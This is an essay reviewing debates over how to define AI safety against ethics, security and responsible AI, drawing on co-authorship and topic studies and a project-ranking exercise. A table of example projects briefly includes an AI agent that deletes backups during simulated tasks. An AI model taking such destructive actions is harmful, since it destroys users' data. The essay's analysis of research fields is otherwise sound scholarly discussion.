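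A critic could say that this leaves out a third purpose of a field, which is to train people and judge their work. Shared methods may matter more for that than shared aims. Surgeons and epidemiologists both want to prevent deaths, but few of them could review each other's papers. Similarly, someone who can check a proof about a vehicle's controller may be unable to judge a set of interviews with bank managers.

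Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that defining AI safety by the methods of safety engineering would exclude philosophical work on instrumental convergence and proposals to license models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Most people would call both AI safety. This is a good reason not to define the field by one method, but it doesn't show that one group of reviewers could judge everything in it.

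### What the projects have in common

The next premise is that the aim of reducing harm unites the field better than rival aims do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to defining AI safety by catastrophe because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its results apply to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. A definition that covers research on the instructions but not on the hate speech splits one problem in two. They conclude that any narrower definition would lose such connections, and any wider one would add projects with no common aim.

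However, work on fairness and transparency has aims besides reducing harm. If a bank's model correctly turns down a loan application, for example, the applicant may still have a right to know why, even if the explanation would not prevent any harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept this and place such work outside AI safety, along with research on who may legitimately hold power over AI. They say that accountability is mainly about justice for people whom AI has already harmed. These exclusions answer the charge that their definition is too broad to mean anything, but they also mean that "AI safety" can't replace the other labels. One project can still belong to several fields on their account. A responsible AI group that studies who should be able to veto a credit model would be doing safety research if it wanted to prevent bad loans, but perhaps not if it wanted to know who is entitled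 to decide. And if a rival steals a company's model weights, it isn't obvious that an AI system has harmed anybody.

Defining a field by its aims can also separate similar work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that under the catastrophic definition, two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems would count as safety research. Their own broader definition has a milder version of this problem. If two teams run the same interpretability experiment, one to prevent harm and the other out of curiosity, only the first is doing AI safety. The broader definition would exclude fewer people, since most researchers would find it easier to mention harm than superintelligence, but it would also give almost all of them a reason to mention harm in grant applications.

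### Would a broad field reduce more harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to show that their definition would do the most good. The first chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first would prevent the most harm, because the other two would automatically pass over good projects. They add that work on existing systems is easier to assess than work on future ones, and that companies could exploit a narrow definition by talking about safety while resisting effective regulation.

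A broad label may hide priorities, though. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. One would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million, or 80 expected deaths prevented among 8 billion people. The other would prevent 40 deaths from missed diagnoses. The extinction project looks twice as good, but if its estimate is ten times too high, the medical project is five times better. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction well enough to rule out an error that large. A funder that says it works on catastrophic risk tells applicants roughly how it handles this uncertainty. A funder of "AI safety" in the broad sense has to make the same choice, but applicants can't tell from the label how it will choose.

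Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to a related worry, that work on catastrophes would lose support in a broad field. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still get support if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it doesn't. The reply is fair, but applicants would still have to find out how each funder had judged this work against the alternatives.

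The comparison between the three communities also somewhat favors the first by design. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe that community as choosing projects on merit, so it is unsurprising that it does best. A real field with a broad name could still give most of its money to fashionable topics. Their argument needs a further premise, that the way people define a field changes whom they work with and what they fund.

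### Do separate labels keep researchers apart?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* provides the most direct evidence on who works with whom. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. From these they built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written one together.

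Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of ties were between authors in the same group, either safety or ethics. Their percentages imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would put only about half of the ties within a group.

This figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller assign authors to groups by the keywords in their papers, and a joint paper counts towards the grouping of everyone who wrote it, so two people who write only with each other will always be in the same group. The statistical tests shuffle the groups or the ties at random, so they can't correct for this. 51% of the authors in the network had both safety and ethics keywords in their work, which also makes it harder to describe safety and ethics as two separate communities.

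The other results are mixed. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the share is still 52.9% when the group labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide. They also found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author can reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs within safety and 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

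The study also does not show that labels cause the separation. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by subject matter, not by what researchers called their field, and their list of ethics keywords includes both "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI". They attribute the divide to separate conferences, funding and university departments, and to different methods and intellectual histories. Any of these could keep researchers apart even if they shared a label. Researchers may also adopt different labels because they already work apart.

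A study that followed researchers through a change of label would be more informative. Schmidt Sciences dropped "safety" from the title of its funding call, and comparing its applicants before and after might reveal an effect, although the grants also became much larger.

There is less evidence about citations. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes Roytburg and Miller's work as a study of citation patterns, but they studied co-authorship instead because they considered citations a noisy signal. Safety and ethics researchers who never write together may still read and cite one another.

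### Similar subjects, different purposes

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. It covers 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from sources such as AI companies, research institutes and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then measured how similar the two sets of papers were in each year.

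Safety and ethics papers have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. This counts against the claim that separate labels stop ideas from spreading, since the labels stayed separate throughout. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform.

One of the two authors also sorted all 3,550 papers by risk and by proposed remedy. Ethics and safety researchers both worry about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They sometimes use the same tools for different purposes. Ethics researchers use autoencoders (neural networks that learn a new representation of data by reconstructing it) to study bias, while safety researchers use them to find concepts inside a model that people can understand. Ethics researchers tend to value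 explanations for helping people hold someone accountable after a failure, and safety researchers for possibly preventing the failure. Involving affected people in the research is common in ethics but almost absent from safety, and the ethics papers do not cover monitoring a model's written reasoning.

These results partly support the view that shared methods matter more than shared aims, since an autoencoder specialist could review papers from both fields. They don't explain why the fields are separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out the sociology of the two communities and the influence of funding, which they think may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges.

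Their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, is more relevant to whether safety researchers already work on everyday harm. They searched two academic databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following links from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

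This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that a definition based on catastrophe would exclude much of the field. The search terms partly explain the result, because a search for "robust" will return many papers about noisy data. *AI Safety for Everyone* also leaves out online forums and most preprints, where researchers discuss much of the work on catastrophic risk. It favours a broad field but bases it on older safety practice, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject as too narrow a basis. So even people who want one broad label disagree about what the work it covers has in common.

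### Keeping the labels but defining them strictly

Researchers could keep several labels and agree on exactly what each one means, instead of widening one label. For example, the intent rule assigns accidents to safety and attacks to security. Strict definitions would help reviewers most, because a conference could send every paper labelled "security" to someone who knows how to assess an attacker.

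*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends something similar for "alignment", a word with at least three meanings in AI research. Under its proposal, authors would state what they are trying to align and how they measure success. Major conferences would separate the kinds of alignment research in their submission tracks and recruit reviewers for each.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead want the same conferences to publish research on both social and catastrophic harms. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A conference could partly satisfy both sides by accepting both kinds of work but assigning them to different reviewers. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups can share a venue and still misunderstand each other. Problems that involve both fields then get neglected, and researchers in one field may reinvent what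 those in the other already know.

Strict definitions would also leave some people without a label they could accept. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which is general and vague, from a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of it. Most people accept the concept of justice, for example, but have different conceptions of it. Similarly, a researcher can want AI to be safe but object to a conception of AI safety that gives superintelligence a special place in human history. If a conference adopted that conception as its strict definition, the researcher would have to find another label. A looser definition would let the researcher keep the label and argue for a better conception.

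### Stating the harm, cause and method

Research groups could also keep their labels and agree on a taxonomy, a set of categories for stating in each paper the harm it addresses, the cause and the method. The table shows how this might work for four projects.

| Project | Harm | Cause | Method | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | Car crash | Attacker | Attack on a real sign | Safety, security, trustworthy AI |
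| A medical model that misses more cases in one group | Untreated disease | Unrepresentative training data | Error rates for each group | Safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI |
| An agent that deletes backups | Lost files | Rare mix of ordinary conditions | Simulated tasks | Safety, trustworthy AI |
| Managers who approve a model without reading its test results | Any harm the tests would have revealed | Poor oversight | Interviews and company records | Responsible AI |

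A security researcher could find the first project by searching for attackers, whatever field the project claimed to belong to. A hospital could find the second by searching for missed diagnoses, without anyone having to decide whether biased medicine is a safety problem.

The system would need to let authors name a right instead of a harm, since a project on people's right to an explanation, for example, might have no harm to report. The lists of categories could also grow too long for most authors to use consistently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh needed 116 detailed categories of risk and 149 of remedies to sort the papers they reviewed. Shorter lists would be easier to use but would hide some differences.

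Security specialists have considered whether agreeing on terms is worth the effort. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked 68 possible projects, one of which was a standard taxonomy explaining what "AI security" means and how it relates to trustworthiness, control and alignment. The research organisation RAND and the AI security company Irregular ran the exercise. They began with five interviews, which helped them draw up a list of 60 ideas. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and researchers counted how many serious attempts already existed. The ranking by cost-effectiveness used this formula:

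cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula divides the credit among the teams working on a problem. If three teams are already working on it, a fourth gets a quarter of the value.

Gekker and colleagues listed the taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness. It was tenth on the raw scores but moved up because the published list omits an auditing project already listed among the most important. The taxonomy missed the top ten for importance, scoring 15.2 compared with 35.2 for the tenth project. It therefore ranked well for cost-effectiveness mainly because it looked cheap and few people were already working on it.

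Even the cost-effectiveness ranking is fragile. Before averaging the ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Only one set of ratings fits the published average and spread for the taxonomy: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. The single 5 supplied 100 of the 152 points. If that person had chosen 4, the average would have fallen from 15.2 to 6.2 and the taxonomy's cost-effectiveness from 0.51 to about 0.21, putting it eleventh at best on the raw scores. Everyone at the workshop was also an expert in cybersecurity and AI, in AI policy and national security, or in both, and people who study fairness might have voted differently.

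Gekker and colleagues suggest a glossary of competing definitions and joint workshops for researchers in security, safety, alignment, trustworthy AI and ethics. They warn that standardising terms too early could suppress useful differences, and that some arguments about words are really about assumptions or goals. Asking authors to name the harm, cause and method addresses this warning better than one broad label or a set of strict ones, because people can describe a project in the same way while disagreeing about how much it matters.

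They also recommend testing whether new definitions help people understand one another. A conference could ask a random half of its authors to state the harm, cause and method at the top of their papers, then check whether reviewers of those papers agree more often about what the work has shown.
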